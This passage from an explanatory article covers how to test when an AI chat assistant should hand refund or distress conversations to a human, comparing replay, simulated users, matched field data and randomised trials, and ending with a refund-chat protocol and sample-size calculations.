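A good test would collect both kinds of label. One group of annotators reads whole chats and marks the onset. A second group reads each chat turn by turn and stops when they would call in a colleague. If the first group chooses turn 3 of the refund chat and the second stops at turn 4, an alarm in turn 5 comes two turns after the error but only one turn later than a careful human reader would have acted.

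### Four ways to run the test

Researchers can use better labels to measure how late an alarm was, but to learn whether an earlier one would have helped, they need a test designed to answer that question.

| Design | What it can show about cause | Use in a crisis setting |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded chats | When an alarm would have gone off, but not what would have happened next | Possible, with strong privacy protection |
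| Simulated users | Whether earlier handoffs help users who behave as the designer assumed | The safest option, because nobody is in danger |
| Matched field data | An effect of timing, if the records include everything that influenced both the timing and the outcome | Possible, because the study doesn't change anyone's care |
| Random assignment of the alarm rule | The effect of using one rule instead of another | Only if nobody gets less help than they would now |

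**Replay** takes few resources and lets researchers compare many detectors on identical conversations. It works well for a detector that only monitors the assistant from the original chats. If a new assistant writes different replies, the recorded user messages may no longer fit them. To guard against this in DistressBench, Rein and colleagues checked a sample of 18 conversations with four models and required at least 90% of the transitions to be plausible. But they note that a fixed script can't test how an assistant adapts to a user who escalates.

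Recordings are also less useful past the point of the original handoff. In the refund chat, a person takes over at turn 8, so a replay can't show how a detector that waits longer would have behaved.

**Simulated users** can respond to what the assistant does, and the designer knows when the distress begins because they wrote it into the scenario. In a pilot task at the 2025 eRisk competition, systems interviewed 12 simulated people and estimated how depressed each one was. Three clinical psychologists interviewed the draft characters, rated how realistic they were, and agreed on the correct answers. eRisk's *Call for Participation* for 2026 again includes a task in which systems talk to language models.

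A simulation's designer has to assume how much harm a late handoff does. If the designer decides that customers leave after four failures, the test will show that handing over after five is too late. Simulations are good for finding mistakes, such as a rule that transfers customers whose problem is already solved, but not for estimating how many real customers an earlier handoff would keep.

**Matched field data** come from real customers, but as in the Alibaba study, matching can correct only for differences that appear in the records. A simple comparison also makes early handoffs look better than they are. A chat that reaches a person in turn 8 has already gone seven turns without a solution, while chats handed over in turn 3 include some that the assistant would have solved in turn 4.

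To avoid this, an analyst can match each chat handed over at turn 3 with one that looked the same up to turn 3 but stayed with the assistant then, whatever happened later. The result may still be wrong if supervisors stepped in for reasons that aren't in the log.

**Random assignment** removes that problem. The software runs an early and a late alarm rule in every chat but acts on only one, chosen at random. Researchers then compare the chats in which the early rule went off. Until it goes off, the two groups differ only by chance. After that, one group reaches a person immediately, and the other does so later or not at all.

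Earlier handoffs can lengthen the wait for everybody in the queue, including customers under the late rule, so comparing individual customers misses some of the added wait. The company can instead switch the whole team between the rules in randomly chosen blocks of time.

### What is acceptable in a crisis?

Nobody should randomly delay help for someone who may be suicidal. If the current system would show a crisis line or alert a relative at a certain point, every participant has to get at least that response at that point.

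Researchers can still test additions to the usual response. For example, an assistant could ask half of the users with weak signs of risk a direct question about suicide, earlier than it does now. Everyone who reached the existing threshold would still get the usual response. This trial is defensible as long as experts are unsure whether the early question helps people or drives them away. Researchers could also randomise how the assistant offers a handoff, such as with a button that opens a chat with a counsellor or one that starts a call.

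Such a trial would need an ethics committee's approval, an independent group with the power to stop it, and a plan for helping anyone the researchers find to be in danger. If the evidence already clearly favours an earlier response, the company should introduce it for everyone.

### A protocol for refund chats

The following plan is for a company whose assistant currently hands over when a sentiment monitor detects anger. Under the proposed rule, the assistant would hand over at the third request for the same thing or when the monitor detects anger, whichever comes first, so the handoff would never be later than under the current rule.

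1. **Label.** Two people independently read 300 failed and 300 successful chats and mark the range of turns in which a handoff would have been reasonable. Two others do the same while seeing one turn at a time. The company reports raw agreement as well as kappa, and rewrites the instructions if the ranges overlap in fewer than three-quarters of the failed chats.
2. **Replay.** The company runs both rules on these chats and reports the share of failures caught within two turns of onset, along with false alarms per 1,000 healthy chats.
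3. **Simulate.** Simulated customers include one who repeats a question after getting the refund and one who leaves without saying so. The company fixes any errors before real customers encounter them.
4. **Randomise.** The company divides its opening hours into two-hour blocks and randomly assigns a rule to each. The software records when both rules would have gone off in every chat.
5. **Protect.** Customers who ask for a person get one under either rule. A separate crisis detector runs in every chat and is not part of the trial.

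The main outcome is whether the customer contacts the company again about the same problem within seven days. Because some customers give up for good, staff also check a random sample of accounts to see whether the correct refund arrived. The other outcomes are:

- detection delay and response delay, measured separately in the sample
- silent abandonment
- staff time per customer, including repeat contacts
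- the average wait for everyone in the queue
- handoffs that left the person nothing to do

Before the test, the company should decide how much extra staff time it would accept for a given drop in repeat contacts. Otherwise it could justify its preferred rule by citing whichever outcome favours it.

### How many chats would it take?

For a comparison of two percentages, the standard approximation for the number of chats in each group is:

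n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the shares of customers who come back under the two rules. The value 1.96 gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

The table uses the Alibaba experiment's repeat-contact rate of 43% as the rate under the current rule.

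| Repeat contacts under the new rule | Chats needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 42% | 38,400 |
| 40% | 4,230 |
| 37% | 1,040 |

A drop of three points, half the gap that followed emotional alarms at Alibaba, is a reasonable target.

These numbers count only chats in which the new rule was triggered. If that happens in 15% of chats, the company needs about 28,200 chats in each group to get 4,230 that trigger the rule. If it compared all chats instead, the effect would shrink from 3 points to 0.45 points, and the trial would need about 190,000 chats in each group.

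Assigning the rules by time block increases the number of alarms needed, because chats in the same two hours share staff, queues and technical faults. The usual correction is to multiply that number by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of chats per block and r measures how similar they are. With 50 alarms per block and an assumed r of 0.02, the factor is 1.98. The trial then needs about 8,380 alarms in each group, or 335 blocks in total, which would take 67 days at five blocks a day. Leaving out the first few minutes of each block, when staff are still working through the previous queue, would make the trial slightly longer.

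The same formula shows which outcomes a crisis trial could measure. If 20% of flagged users now contact a crisis line and an added early question might raise this to 25%, a trial would need about 1,090 users in each group to detect the increase, before any correction for blocks. If the outcome were serious harm that affected 1 in 1,000 flagged users within a month, the trial would need about 47,000 users in each group to have the same chance of detecting a halving of the risk.
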